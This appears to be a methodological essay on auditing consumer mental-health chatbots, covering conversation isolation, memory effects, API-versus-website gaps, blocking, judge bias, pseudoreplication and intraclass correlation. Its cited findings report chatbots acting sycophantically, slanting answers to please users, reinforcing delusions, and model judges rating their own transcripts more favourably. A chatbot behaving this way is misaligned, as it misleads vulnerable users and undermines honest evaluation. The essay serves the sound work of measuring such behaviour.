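A chatbot auditor can test isolation before the main audit by comparing two groups of new accounts that are set up identically. The first group holds only the mania conversation. The second holds a depression conversation first, with the safeguards the auditor plans to use in place. If the safeguards work, both groups should score about the same on the mania conversation. Each group needs many conversations because chatbot replies vary much more than search results, which could make a small leak hard to detect. A simpler check is to plant an unusual fact in one conversation, such as the name of an imaginary pet, and ask about it in another. A correct answer proves that something leaked, but a leak is still possible if the answer is wrong.

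### How much stored memory changes answers

*PersistBench*, published in February 2026, suggests that stored memories can have a very large effect on replies, which would justify these precautions. Each of its 500 test cases pairs a set of invented memories, ten on average, with one question from the user. In 200 cases, some of the memories are irrelevant to the question, and the model fails if it uses them. In another 200, the memories include the user's beliefs or self-image, the question calls for an objective answer, and the model fails if it slants the answer to please the user. The remaining 100 cases check whether models use memories when they should.

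Pulipaka and colleagues tested 18 models, generating three separate replies to each of the 400 risky cases and counting a case as failed if any of the three was bad. The median model failed 53% of the cases with irrelevant memories and 97.8% of the cases about pleasing the user. The median failure rates for a single reply were lower, at 28% and about 87%. GPT-5.2 failed 4% of the cases with irrelevant memories, while a version of Qwen3 failed 91%.

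Because the search program had selected cases that made models fail, the controls are more informative than the headline failure rates. In a sample of 50 cases, the team kept the questions and swapped in memories from other cases. Failure rates for pleasing the user, which had ranged from 59% to 100% across the models tested, fell to between 6% and 42%, so the content of the memories must have caused most of the failures. With no memories at all, five models still failed about 30% of the time on average, though the judge's access to the memories may have inflated that figure.

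In a mental-health audit, a simulated user may seek agreement with a distorted belief. If the chatbot stores that belief during the first replicate, it may be more likely to agree in the second.

Answers in real accounts can differ greatly from those in a clean test. Wang, Ho and Koyejo compared the replies their 800 participants received with replies from repeated API calls to the same models, GPT-4o mini and Gemini 2.0 Flash. When asked for companies the user might like, the models recommended Tesla 93% of the time through the API and 35% of the time in people's own accounts. Memory is only one possible reason for the gap, because the websites also add hidden instructions and the participants were in different places.

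Another of their experiments separates the effect of history more cleanly, because it used the API throughout. The researchers placed old conversations from a public collection before 514 multiple-choice questions, simulating ten users with different histories. For 23% of the questions, GPT-4o mini gave at least one answer that had not appeared in ten runs without a history, and Gemini did so for 25%. Another ten runs without a history would probably have produced some new answers too, so these percentages overstate the effect. Still, the histories were random conversations unrelated to the questions. A previous replicate of the same mental-health conversation is far more relevant to the next one and could easily influence it more.

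### A protocol for testing consumer chatbots

The most thorough example of isolation on consumer websites comes from a study published in September 2026. Wang, Baumann and colleagues (2026), in *API Benchmark Scores Do Not Reliably Transfer to Chatbot Interfaces*, wanted to know whether tests run through an API predict how the same company's website behaves. They compared seven versions of ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini with the closest matching API models, using nine sets of questions on knowledge, reasoning, social bias and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). They asked every question in five separate trials and took these precautions:

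- They created five accounts for ChatGPT and three each for Claude and Gemini, and rotated the trials among them. All accounts with one company had the same subscription and settings.
- Every trial started with a new Chrome profile that contained no cookies or other stored data.
- They switched off memory and other personalisation, and deleted any stored conversations before each run.
- Their program opened a new chat and selected the model again before every question.
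- The program waited until every website and API session was ready, then submitted the same question to all of them within seconds.
- It filed each reply under the model, the question and the trial number, and never overwrote a saved reply.

Rotating accounts prevents a quirk in one account from affecting all five trials. But the team had only three Claude accounts for the five trials, so it had to reuse some and still needed to switch memory off. Submitting questions to the website and the API at the same time protects the comparison between them. If the team had tested one in March and the other in May, a model update in between would have looked like a difference between the two. When the program restarted after a crash, it skipped questions it had already saved. Without the trial number in the filing system, it could have treated a reply from the first trial as the result of the second.

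The team also used 200 questions about social bias to check whether accounts differed. Accuracy varied by no more than 1.2 percentage points between accounts for the Claude and Gemini models. For ChatGPT it ranged from 90.7% to 93.9%, a difference that may be due to chance (*p* = 0.08).

It is unclear whether each bias question had its own chat. The method description has a new chat for every question, but an appendix describes the bias questions as running one after another in a single session, with the earlier ones still in the history. The team also ran those questions in fresh chats on two systems. Claude Haiku 4.5 scored 83.1% in fresh chats and 84.0% in the main runs, and ChatGPT scored 93.7% and 93.9%. Neither difference was statistically significant. This is reassuring for short multiple-choice questions, but ten turns about a user's state of mind would leave much more in the history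 that could affect the next conversation.

Even with all these precautions, accuracy was on average 3.4 percentage points higher through the APIs than on the websites. Test-retest agreement, the probability that two runs of the same question are both right or both wrong, was 2.1 points higher.

| System | Accuracy lead of the API (points) | Agreement between runs, API | Agreement between runs, website |
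|---|---|---|---|
| GPT 5.3 Instant | 2.4 | 95.0% | 91.2% |
| GPT 5.4 Thinking | 4.6 | 96.5% | 90.9% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 3.7 | 96.7% | 95.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 2.6 | 97.8% | 96.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 2.4 | 98.4% | 97.8% |
| Gemini 3 Flash Fast | 4.3 | 97.1% | 96.1% |
| Gemini 3 Flash Thinking | 1.9 | 96.8% | 95.2% |

Two runs disagreed 3.1% of the time through the API and 5.2% of the time on the websites, which is about two thirds more often. An audit that uses only an API may therefore underestimate how much a consumer product varies between replicates.

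The systems' rankings also changed. The correlation between their API and website rankings averaged 0.52 (1 would mean identical rankings) across the nine question sets. It was close to zero on some sets where all the systems scored almost the same.

The questions most relevant to a mental-health audit are those on sycophancy, which come in pairs. In one version, a person describes a dispute in which they were in the right and asks for a verdict. In the other, the roles are reversed, so the person asking was in the wrong. A chatbot that sides with the person asking both times counts as sycophantic. On average, the chatbots avoided this in 79.1% of pairs through the API but only 67.2% on the websites. Claude Haiku 4.5 fell from 72.6% to 44.2%, while GPT 5.3 Instant did slightly better on the website. So an API audit could make some consumer products look less sycophantic than they are.

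Memory is unlikely to explain these gaps, since the team had switched it off. Adding publicly circulated copies of the websites' hidden instructions to the API requests lowered agreement between runs from 97.2% to 95.4%, close to the websites' 94.8%. The instructions may therefore account for much of the extra variation. Neither the instructions nor changes to the temperature closed the gap in accuracy. The team could not confirm that each website and API ran exactly the same version of a model, so the cause of the accuracy gap remains unknown.

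### Testing chatbots that remember their users

Isolating conversations makes tests less realistic. Wang, Ho and Koyejo argue that tests on a system without memory fail to show how chatbots behave in practice, because most people use products with memory. Their example is an educational chatbot that passes a safety test but becomes less safe as it builds up a history with a child. The same concern applies to mental health, where the users most at risk may be those who return every day for months. A test of their first conversation is weak evidence of how the chatbot will behave in their hundredth.

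This is a good reason to test chatbots with memory, but not to let memories carry over from one replicate to the next. Memories that carry over depend on the order in which the auditor happened to run the conversations, and they mix several simulated patients into one account history, which no real user has.

An auditor can instead make memory one of the test conditions, and so measure the effect that ruined the comparison in the earlier example. The manic user's conversation might be run in three versions: with no memory, with a memory of several months of depression, and with a memory of something unrelated, such as planning a holiday. The holiday version serves the same purpose as the swapped memories in *PersistBench*. If the chatbot behaves differently with the depression memory but not with the holiday memory, the difference comes from the memory's content rather than from having any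 memory at all.

Each replicate needs its own copy of the account history. If the auditor builds one account with a history of depression and holds all three mania conversations on it, the second conversation may draw on the first. The auditor should instead set up three new accounts, give each the same history, and hold one test conversation on each.

The auditor can build the history in two ways. Through an API, the auditor can write the memories and insert the same text at the start of every replicate, as Pulipaka and colleagues did. This keeps the history identical but skips the step in which a real product selects what to store. On a consumer website, the auditor can send the same earlier messages to each new account and let the product generate the memories. These will differ somewhat between accounts, because the chatbot's replies vary and it may store different facts each time. Real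 users face that variation too, so it belongs in the results. Before the test conversation begins, the auditor should save whatever the memory page shows.

The second method requires many more conversations. Testing three versions of one cell with three replicates each takes nine conversations instead of three. If each of the two histories takes five earlier conversations to build, the six replicates with memory need another 30. Adding one memory condition to every cell of SIM-VAIL would double its 810 conversations to 1,620, not counting those that build the histories. Most auditors would have to limit memory tests to the few profiles where they expect history to matter most.

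It is also hard to know what a realistic history looks like. When Wang, Ho and Koyejo gave models short invented descriptions of the user, the recommendations tended to vary even more than in real people's accounts. When they used old chat histories instead, the recommendations varied less than in real accounts. They advise auditors to check simulated histories against data from real users, and companies to give researchers anonymised or synthetic user profiles that resemble real ones.

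## When separate conversations are still not independent

Isolation keeps information from passing between conversations, but it does not guarantee that their scores are independent. Scores are independent only if, once an auditor knows which cell a replicate belongs to, another replicate's score does not help predict its score. Isolated conversations can still share a cause that affects their scores, just as two students who sit an exam in separate rooms will both do badly if the paper contains a misprint.

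### Three conversations in a minute or over three months

In an invented example, an auditor holds three isolated conversations with the manic user within one minute in January, and they score 7, 8 and 8. Another auditor holds one conversation a month from January to March, and they score 8, 3 and 2. Between January and February, the company updated the chatbot to ask about sleep more often.

Both auditors isolated their conversations equally well, but they sampled different populations. The one-minute set samples conversations with the January version, while the three-month set samples the service people used over the winter. A company deciding whether to release a particular version needs the one-minute kind of set, but a regulator who wants to know what the public encountered needs conversations from several dates.

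The one-minute conversations therefore count as independent when the claim is about the January version. If the auditor drops the date and writes that "the chatbot" encourages manic users, they no longer do, because all three conversations used that same version. The three-month set has only one conversation per date, so the auditor cannot tell whether a difference between conversations comes from an update or from chance.

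A formula shows how the two kinds of variation combine. Let *σ_d* be the standard deviation of the chatbot's average score between dates, and *σ* the standard deviation between conversations on the same date. An auditor who spreads *n* conversations evenly over *k* dates estimates the long-run average with a standard error of

√(*σ_d*² / *k* + *σ*² / *n*)

The table uses invented values of 1 point for *σ_d* and 2 points for *σ*.

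| Conversations | Dates | Standard error (points) |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1 | 1.53 |
| 3 | 3 | 1.29 |
| 30 | 1 | 1.06 |
| 30 | 3 | 0.68 |

Even a thousand conversations on a single date would leave a standard error of about 1 point, because only more dates reduce the first term.

### What isolated conversations can share

The model version is the most obvious shared cause. Some API names refer to a fixed version, while others point to whatever version the company currently uses, so an auditor who uses the same name in two different months may reach two different models. The date can matter even when the model stays the same, because the company may change its safety filters or hidden instructions.

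Requests can also take different routes. Weilnhammer and colleagues reached their nine chatbots through OpenRouter, which forwards requests to the companies that run the models. Several companies may host the same open model with different number formats or settings, and three requests sent in the same minute may well go to the same host. The route can depend on what the user writes. OpenAI announced in 2025 that ChatGPT might move sensitive conversations from GPT-4o to GPT-5 or to a reasoning model.

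The auditor chooses the simulated user and the judge, and each can affect all the conversations in the same way. Fresh sampling changes the simulated user's wording each time, but the same model with the same instructions may favour the same tactics. If it nearly always mentions lost sleep in its opening message, all three replicates give the chatbot an early warning that another simulated user might not have given. Similarly, a lenient judge lowers every score it gives.

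### An API that reversed its behaviour in two months

*LLM Spirals of Delusion* (Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues, 2026), a study of ChatGPT, shows how much the date can matter. The study included 56 conversations of 20 turns each, one for every combination of 14 opening messages and four systems. The opening messages were about subjects such as conspiracies and feelings of special powers. The systems were ChatGPT-4o and ChatGPT-5, each used through both the API and the chat interface. Kimi K2, an open Chinese model, played a trusting person willing to be led into delusional thinking. In the chat interface, research assistants pasted the messages in by hand and used temporary chats to keep one conversation from affecting the next.

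Two research assistants graded each reply for four harmful behaviours, such as reinforcing a delusion, and four protective ones, such as pushing back or suggesting outside help. They rated the strength of each instance from 1 to 3. The table shows the average total strength per turn.

| System | Harmful behaviour | Protective behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-4o, API | 12.70 | 0.29 |
| ChatGPT-4o, chat interface | 7.40 | 2.39 |
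| ChatGPT-5, API | 1.95 | 5.05 |
| ChatGPT-5, chat interface | 2.26 | 3.22 |

ChatGPT-4o looked much worse through the API than through the chat interface, while ChatGPT-5 looked somewhat better. An auditor who used only the API would have overstated the difference between the two models.

The API conversations took place in early October 2025. Kirgis and colleagues compared them with mid-August results for the same 14 opening messages from SpiralBench, the benchmark they had modelled their study on. GPT-5 graded both sets. ChatGPT-4o behaved about the same on both dates. ChatGPT-5 showed roughly ten times as much harmful as protective behaviour in August, but more protective than harmful behaviour in October.

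A change in the simulated user or the grading would probably have shifted ChatGPT-4o's results too, so that model's steady results suggest that ChatGPT-5 itself changed. The API name was "gpt-5-chat-latest", which OpenAI says refers to the GPT-5 version that ChatGPT currently uses, so OpenAI could replace the model without changing the name. The study has no replicates, so it cannot measure how much each opening message's result varies by chance, but chance is unlikely to explain such a large reversal across 14 conversations.

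Ordinary error margins don't reflect such a change. Kirgis and colleagues calculated theirs from the spread between conversations. For harmful behaviour by ChatGPT-5 through the API in October, the 95% interval runs from about 0.7 to 3.2. All 14 conversations used to calculate it come from the same period, so their spread can't show how much results differ between periods.

Repeating an audit soon afterwards does not solve the problem either, because it cannot show how long the results will last. *Revisiting Algorithmic Audits of TikTok* (Mosnar, Tibensky and colleagues, 2025) used automated accounts to find out which user actions influence the videos that TikTok recommends. The team ran some tests twice within a short period, with new accounts, and found no significant differences. An audit about three and a half years earlier had found that following a creator had the most influence, but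 in 2025 the strongest factor was how long an account watched a video. Some of this difference may come from the method, because the team had to rewrite the software and found that following did not seem to work properly on TikTok's website. Still, the close repeats could show only that chance did not explain the 2025 results.

### Run order and blocking

In an audit that compares chatbots, a shared cause distorts the results most when it affects all of one chatbot's conversations and none of the other's. Suppose chatbot A would average 3 and chatbot B would average 4 under the same conditions. The auditor tests A on Monday and B on Tuesday, but an update to the judge on Monday night raises all its scores by 2 points.

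| Run order | Chatbot A | Chatbot B | Apparent difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| A on Monday, B on Tuesday | 3 | 6 | 3 |
| Both on Monday | 3 | 4 | 1 |
| Both on Tuesday | 5 | 6 | 1 |

An auditor who runs both chatbots on both days gets the right difference each day, even though the scores change. Statisticians call this blocking. Each block is a set of runs under the same conditions, here on the same date, and includes every chatbot. The auditor compares chatbots only within a block.

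An audit with three replicates per cell divides easily into blocks. For a design like SIM-VAIL's, the auditor could make three passes through all 270 cells on different dates, with one conversation per cell in each pass. Each cell's replicates would then sample three dates without adding conversations. The within-cell variance would include any changes between dates, so the auditor should save a date and time with every transcript. The methods section of the SIM-VAIL article does not report the dates or order of its 810 conversations.

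The auditor should randomize the order of the cells within each pass. Alternating between chatbots is usually better than finishing one before starting the next, but the alternation can coincide with a regular pattern, such as a server being busiest at the start of each hour. Running conversations simultaneously makes the block as small as possible. Mosnar and colleagues ran each test account alongside a control account, and Wang, Baumann and colleagues similarly submitted each question to websites and APIs within seconds of each other.

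Blocking can reveal a change that affects only one chatbot, but cannot remove it. If chatbot B's score falls from 4 to 1 between passes while A's stays at 3, either B changed or its scores vary a great deal by chance. A control, such as an open model run on the auditor's own machine, makes the cause easier to find. That model does not change between passes, so a clear shift in its scores must come from the simulated user, the judge or the test software.

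### A bias that more replicates cannot remove

An auditor can easily spread conversations over several dates. But most audits use the same simulated user and judge for every conversation, so running more conversations cannot average out a bias in either.

The repeat audit of Claude Sonnet 4.5 in SIM-VAIL shows how much the choice of simulated user and judge can matter. The average was 1.02 ± 0.03 in the main audit and 1.9 ± 0.28 when GPT-5 filled both roles. This difference of 0.88 points is 29 times the main audit's margin, which covers only the variation between conversations with one particular simulated user and judge. Three times as many conversations would have narrowed that margin to about ±0.02 but would not have brought the average closer to 1.9.

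Weilnhammer and colleagues changed the simulated user and the judge together, so the comparison cannot show which caused the shift. GPT-5 may have been a more effective adversary, a stricter judge, or both. They could separate the two effects without running new conversations by having each judge score the other audit's transcripts.

Agreement between judges is a weaker safeguard than it appears. The correlation of 0.91 between SIM-VAIL's two judges shows that they ranked the conversations in nearly the same order. But the correlation would be 1 even if one judge scored every conversation exactly one point higher than the other.

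The test with two paraphrased scoring guides used a measure of agreement that falls when one version gives higher scores overall, and agreement was 0.96. The team also replaced the judge's 1,260-word general instructions with versions of 402 and 897 words, and agreement was again 0.96. These results make it unlikely that the findings depend on the wording of the prompts. But Claude Opus 4.5 was the judge every time, so any bias of that model would have affected all the versions.

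The team also checked whether judges favour models from their own company. Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2 showed no general favouritism, but the gap between the same-company and other-company judges' scores differed significantly between Anthropic's and OpenAI's chatbots. This would happen if one judge were stricter than the other with all chatbots.

*Vulnerability-Amplifying Interaction Loops* (Weilnhammer, Hou and colleagues, 2026), the preprint of the SIM-VAIL article, reports that models judged their own conversations more favourably. Four models that were also target chatbots scored the same 357 conversations, and on average a model rated its own behaviour 0.9 points less concerning than the other three judges did. The main scores for whole conversations avoid this problem, because Claude Opus 4.5, which gave them, was not a target. But Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored the individual turns in every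 conversation, including the 90 in which it was the target, so the scores for its own turns may be too low.

In *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, Messing (2026) measured how much the choice of judge contributes to uncertainty. Three judges scored 141 chatbot replies to prompts from AILuminate, a safety benchmark. Differences between the judges' averages accounted for 43.8% of the variance, and disagreements about particular replies accounted for another 16.7%. In this and a second application, standard errors that ignored such sources of variance were 53% to 70% smaller than the corrected ones.

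More data can make this error worse. In simulations by Messing, intervals that ignored the choice of judge and prompt contained the true value less often as the number of test items grew, because they became narrower without moving closer to the truth.

Messing also calculated how best to spend a larger budget. Compared with one judge and one prompt, three judges with three versions of the scoring prompt would cut the standard error by 49% at nine times the cost. Five versions with eight repeats of each call would cost 120 times as much as the original design and reduce the error by only another 5%. This suggests that an auditor who has already held the conversations should pay for a second judge before asking the same judge again. It does not mean that new conversations are a waste of money, because the repeats only rescored fixed replies.

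A constant bias harms comparisons less than absolute scores. If a judge takes one point off every chatbot's score, the differences between chatbots remain correct. But the disagreements about particular replies suggest that biases are not always constant. SIM-VAIL does not directly test whether its simulated user's bias is constant, since the team re-audited only one chatbot with a different simulated user.

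### What counts as one observation

The experimental unit is the smallest thing that a researcher can independently assign to a condition. Suppose an ecologist burns one field, leaves another alone and measures 50 plants in each. The ecologist assigned fire to a field, not to a plant, so the experiment has two units, not 100. If the burned field was drier to begin with, measuring more plants will not reveal that. In 1984, the ecologist Stuart Hurlbert gave the name pseudoreplication to the error of counting related measurements as if they were independent.

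A chatbot audit produces measurements at several levels, and the level with the most measurements is rarely the right one to use. The table ranks the levels in SIM-VAIL from weakest to strongest as a basis for general claims.

| Possible unit | Number in SIM-VAIL | What it can support |
|---|---|---|
| Rating | More than 90,000 | A description of one exchange |
| Turn | 6,329 | Changes within a conversation |
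| Conversation | 810 | Differences between the tested cells |
| Profile | 30 | Claims about users beyond the tested profiles |

Ratings of the same turn overlap heavily. Across whole conversations, a single underlying scale accounted for 62.4% of the variance in the 13 mental-health dimensions, and the score for concerning behaviour correlated with that scale at 0.97. Thirteen ratings of one conversation therefore provide much less evidence than 13 independent ratings would.

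Turns in a conversation are related because each reply builds on the earlier ones. The conversation is the right unit for comparing chatbots on a fixed set of profiles, because the auditor starts each conversation anew and assigns it to one chatbot.

A claim about people with psychosis in general needs more than repeated conversations with the same profiles. SIM-VAIL has six psychosis profiles, one for each intent, all created by the same three psychiatrists. More conversations with those profiles would show more precisely how chatbots respond to them, but not how chatbots would respond to a seventh profile. The same limit applies to the simulated user and judge. The repeat audit of Claude Sonnet 4.5 involved many conversations but only two pairs of simulated user and judge, so it cannot show how much scores vary between such pairs in general.

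### Effective sample size

When measurements come in groups, an auditor can estimate how many independent measurements they are worth. Suppose each group has *m* measurements with variance *σ*², and any two measurements in a group have correlation *ρ*. The variance of the group's average is

*σ*² × (1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*) / *m*

For independent measurements it would be *σ*² / *m*, so the correlation multiplies the variance by 1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*. Dividing the total number of measurements, *n*, by the same factor gives the effective sample size:

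*n* / (1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*)

SIM-VAIL has 6,329 turns, about eight per conversation. The article does not report the correlation between turns in the same conversation. If we assume it is 0.5, we divide the number of turns by 1 + 7 × 0.5 = 4.5, which gives the equivalent of about 1,400 independent turns. Other assumed correlations give the following results.

| Correlation between turns | Effective number of turns |
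|---|---|
| 0 | 6,329 |
| 0.1 | 3,723 |
| 0.3 | 2,042 |
| 0.5 | 1,406 |
| 0.9 | 867 |
| 1 | 791 |

With a correlation of 1, every turn in a conversation gets the same score, and the effective sample size falls to roughly the number of conversations.

The formula also applies to replicate conversations grouped by cell. In SIM-VAIL, scores of replicates in the same cell had a correlation of 0.75. For an average meant to cover other profiles and chatbots, 810 conversations in groups of three are therefore equivalent to 810 / (1 + 2 × 0.75) = 324 independent ones. Even 324 is an overestimate, because different cells share profiles and chatbots. For a claim about the tested cells alone, all 810 conversations count. An auditor therefore needs to decide what the claim covers before calculating a sample size.

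### SIM-VAIL's analysis of trends across turns

The formula applies to averages. Trends within conversations need a different analysis, because a conversation can score high from start to finish without its scores rising. Weilnhammer and colleagues used a mixed-effects model, which estimates general patterns while allowing for groups in the data. They gave each conversation and each cell a random intercept (its own overall level). This is clearly better than treating every turn as independent.

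The description of the model does not mention random slopes, which would also let risk rise or fall at a different rate in each conversation. Without them, the model assumes that all conversations with the same vulnerability and intent have the same underlying trend. That is doubtful, because the team sorted the conversations into four patterns: low risk throughout, gradual escalation, early escalation and recovery. If trends differ between conversations, the model overstates how much information the turns provide about the average trend.

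This error can make the *F* statistic, which compares an effect with the noise, at most about nine times too large. Ten scores from one conversation contain nine independent differences, and only one of them measures the slope. In the worst case, all the variation within conversations comes from differences in slope, and the model wrongly spreads it over all nine differences. The table applies this worst case to the published values.

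| Effect on concerning behaviour | Published *F* | Worst-case *F* | Needed for *p* < 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scores rise over turns | 517.7 | 57.5 | 3.9 |
| The rise depends on vulnerability | 36.7 | 4.1 | 2.4 |
| The rise depends on intent | 17.1 | 1.9 | 2.2 |

Under the worst-case correction, the general rise in scores easily remains significant, and the difference between vulnerabilities narrowly does. The difference between intents might not, although the true correction is probably much smaller. An auditor could avoid the problem by calculating one slope for each conversation and analysing the 810 slopes.

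The published degrees of freedom also seem too high. They measure how much independent information a statistical model has for estimating noise, and there should be fewer of them than there are scores. The model has 7,289, but the conversations contained only 6,329 turns. The most likely explanation is that the team fitted the model to padded scores. For a separate analysis that sorted conversations into patterns, the team extended each shorter conversation to ten turns by repeating its last score, which gives 810 × 10 = 8,100 scores. Subtracting one for each conversation and one for the trend leaves exactly 7,289.

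The same explanation fits the preprint, which reports 8,060 degrees of freedom for 6,367 turns. A simple model with 30 profile averages and ten trend terms has 40 coefficients, which would leave 8,060 degrees of freedom from 8,100 scores. Neither version says that the trend analysis used padded scores, so this is an inference from the arithmetic.

If scores from conversations that ended early were copied into the remaining turns, 1,771 of the 8,100 scores (22%) are copies that add no information. Copying could also affect the trend, since many conversations ended early because the chatbot had failed, and their high scores would carry into the later turns. When the team continued the shortened conversations with real messages, 83.5% kept the same pattern. The copies are therefore probably a fair guide to how most conversations would have continued, but the model should not count them as new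 observations.

### Conversations that share a beginning on purpose

In the branching experiment, Weilnhammer and colleagues continued each of 482 conversations both with and without a safer message. The dependence between the two branches was an advantage. Both had the same user, chatbot and history, so whatever made a conversation unusually risky affected both. Subtracting one branch's score from the other's removes much of this shared influence.

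If each branch has variance *σ*² and the two have correlation *ρ*, the variance of their difference is 2*σ*²(1 − *ρ*). When *ρ* is 0.75, this is a quarter of the variance for two unrelated conversations, so an auditor needs only a quarter as many pairs for the same precision. Correlation therefore makes a paired comparison more precise, even though it reduces the value of extra turns when estimating an average.

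For the immediate effects, the team compared the branches in pairs, so the analysis correctly uses 482 differences rather than 964 separate scores.

The analysis of how long the effect of a safer chatbot reply lasted is less clear. It followed both branches for up to five replies, giving as many as 4,820 scores. The methods section describes a linear model with terms for the branch, the turn and their interaction, but none for the conversation. Ignoring the pairing tends to overstate the uncertainty, while treating five replies from one branch as independent tends to understate it. These errors may partly cancel out, but readers can't tell by how much from the published result. A simpler method would be to average the difference between branches across the replies in each pair and analyse the 482 averages.

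The pairs also share a source, because Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote all the safer messages, using one set of instructions for each experiment. The results therefore show how well its rewrites worked, and rewrites by another model or a human therapist might work better or worse.

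## How variance divides between repeats, profiles and chatbots

Two conversations in an audit can get different scores because they involve different chatbots or user profiles, or by chance. An auditor who knows how much each of these contributes to the variance can work out how much to trust a chatbot's average score, and whether to use the next batch of conversations for repeats or new profiles.

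### The parts of a score

Statisticians write the score of one conversation as a sum:

score = overall average + chatbot + profile + chatbot-by-profile interaction + replicate error

The chatbot term is the gap between one chatbot's average and the average of all the chatbots. The profile term is the same kind of gap for one simulated user. The interaction is the effect specific to a pairing of chatbot and profile, such as when a generally careful chatbot responds poorly to manic users. Replicate error is the gap between one conversation and the long-run average for the same chatbot and profile.

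The three conversations in the invented mania cell scored 2, 3 and 8. Suppose that all the conversations in the audit average 3.5, this chatbot is usually 0.5 points worse than the others, and this profile usually adds 1 point.

| Part of the score | First conversation | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overall average | 3.5 | 3.5 | 3.5 |
| Chatbot | +0.5 | +0.5 | +0.5 |
| Profile | +1.0 | +1.0 | +1.0 |
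| Interaction (estimated) | −0.7 | −0.7 | −0.7 |
| Replicate error (estimated) | −2.3 | −1.3 | +3.7 |
| Score | 2 | 3 | 8 |

The first three parts predict a score of 5. The conversations average 4.3, so the estimated interaction is −0.7. The difference between each conversation's score and 4.3 is replicate error.

If the auditor had held only the third conversation, the score would have been 3 points above the prediction. This chatbot might be especially bad with manic users, or the difference might be chance. With one conversation per cell, an auditor can measure only the sum of the interaction and the replicate error. A second conversation lets the auditor separate them, because the interaction affects both conversations equally while the replicate error differs.

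### How the variance divides in SIM-VAIL

Weilnhammer and colleagues do not publish the sizes of these components, but we can estimate them from the *F* statistics for concerning behaviour. Each *F* is the variation linked to an effect divided by the variation between replicates of the same cell, so we can express the components as multiples of the replicate variance.

Weilnhammer and colleagues report an *F* of 4.65 for the interaction of chatbot with vulnerability (32 degrees of freedom), 2.31 for chatbot with intent (40) and, in a figure caption, 1.6 for all three combined (160). The average, weighted by degrees of freedom, is 2.14. Replicate error alone would produce 1, and each cell has three replicates, so the interaction variance is (2.14 − 1) / 3 = 0.38 times the replicate error variance. The same method gives the other components.

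| Component | Variance (replicate error = 1) | Share of total |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbot | 1.11 | 31% |
| Profile | 1.08 | 30% |
| Chatbot-by-profile interaction | 0.38 | 11% |
| Replicate error | 1.00 | 28% |

Chance differences between conversations were nearly as large as those between the nine chatbots. The interaction between chatbot and profile was much smaller, so a chatbot that did badly with one profile tended to do badly with the others too.

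These shares are rough, especially the one for chatbots, because nine chatbots are too few to estimate a variance precisely. In a tutorial with simulated data, *How many prompts, models, and runs?* (Kishore, 2026) estimates the variance between three models at 0.077, with a 95% interval from 0.020 to 4.136. The interval for replicate error, which came from thousands of ratings, was much narrower, from 0.104 to 0.112.

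### What the intraclass correlation measures

The intraclass correlation (ICC) reduces the four components to two. It puts everything that stays the same within a cell (chatbot, profile and interaction) into the between-cell variance, *σ_b*², and leaves replicate error as the within-cell variance, *σ_w*². For a single conversation,

ICC(1,1) = *σ_b*² / (*σ_b*² + *σ_w*²)

*Answering the persona, not the person* (2026), a study of language models that answer surveys as invented people, explains that an intraclass correlation (ICC) of 1 means the model gives identical answers each time it plays the same person. When the ICC is 0, the answers it gives as different people differ no more than its repeated answers as one person.

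The first number in the brackets identifies the design. A 1 means that the replicates have no order that matters, so the first conversation in one cell has no special link to the first conversation in another. The second number is the number of conversations that the auditor averages. Averaging *k* replicates divides the within-cell variance by *k* and leaves the between-cell variance alone:

ICC(1,*k*) = *σ_b*² / (*σ_b*² + *σ_w*² / *k*)

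SIM-VAIL's ICC(1,1) is 0.75. If the total variance is 1, then *σ_b*² is 0.75 and *σ_w*² is 0.25. With three replicates, the within-cell part falls to 0.083, and 0.75 / 0.833 = 0.90. Writing *r* for ICC(1,1), the general rule is

ICC(1,*k*) = *kr* / (1 + (*k* − 1)*r*)

which for SIM-VAIL is 3 × 0.75 / (1 + 2 × 0.75) = 2.25 / 2.5 = 0.90, the value that Weilnhammer and colleagues report. A fourth replicate would raise it to 0.92 and a tenth to 0.97.

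The published *F* statistics provide a check on these figures. According to the tutorial *Intraclass correlation*, the mean square between groups estimates *kσ_b*² + *σ_w*², and the mean square within groups estimates *σ_w*². If *F* is the ratio of the two, ICC(1,1) is (*F* − 1) / (*F* + *k* − 1). The average *F* across all the differences between SIM-VAIL's cells is about 8.26, which gives 0.71 for one replicate and 0.88 for the mean of three, both slightly below the published values. The SIM-VAIL article does not state which score its ICCs describe, so they may describe something other than concerning behaviour.

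One of the psychiatrists on the team scored the third replicate of every cell, and the ICC between those scores and the automated judge's was 0.73, close to the 0.75 between repeated conversations. Replacing the judge with a psychiatrist therefore seems to have changed the scores about as much as replacing the conversation with a new one. The comparison is loose because the 0.73 is an ICC(3,1), which ignores any constant gap between two raters.

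### Why a high ICC reveals little about a single cell

An ICC rises when the cells become more different, even if the chatbots are no more consistent. In *Stable Personas* (2026), language models played people with high, moderate or low levels of ADHD symptoms, or had no assigned persona, in 50 separate runs. The persona accounted for about 90% of the variance and repeated conversations for about 7%. The persona's share was probably so large in part because the personas were designed to differ in the trait that the researchers measured. The same study describes the models' behaviour without a persona as unstable.

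SIM-VAIL's ICC is high partly because its nine chatbots differ so much. A company that tests only its own chatbot does not have that variation. Removing the chatbot component from the estimates above leaves a between-cell variance of 1.46, while the replicate variance stays at 1, so the ICC for a typical single chatbot is about 0.59. By the rule above, the mean of three replicates has an ICC of 0.81 instead of 0.90.

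The ICC is almost meaningless for a chatbot that scores near the end of the scale. Claude Sonnet 4.5's average of 1.02 means that its 90 conversations scored a total of only two points above the minimum. The published margin of ±0.03 is consistent with two conversations scoring 2 and 88 scoring 1. The ICC for this chatbot alone would be about zero if those two conversations were in different cells, and 0.5 if they were in the same cell. Either way, the chatbot got nearly the same score every time, and an ICC of zero would not show that.

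A pooled ICC also averages over cells that may behave very differently. Suppose every cell in one audit has a within-cell variance of 1, while in another audit nine out of ten cells give the same score every time and the tenth has a variance of 10. Both audits have the same average within-cell variance and could have the same ICC, but in the second the chatbot is much less predictable for one group of users than for the rest.

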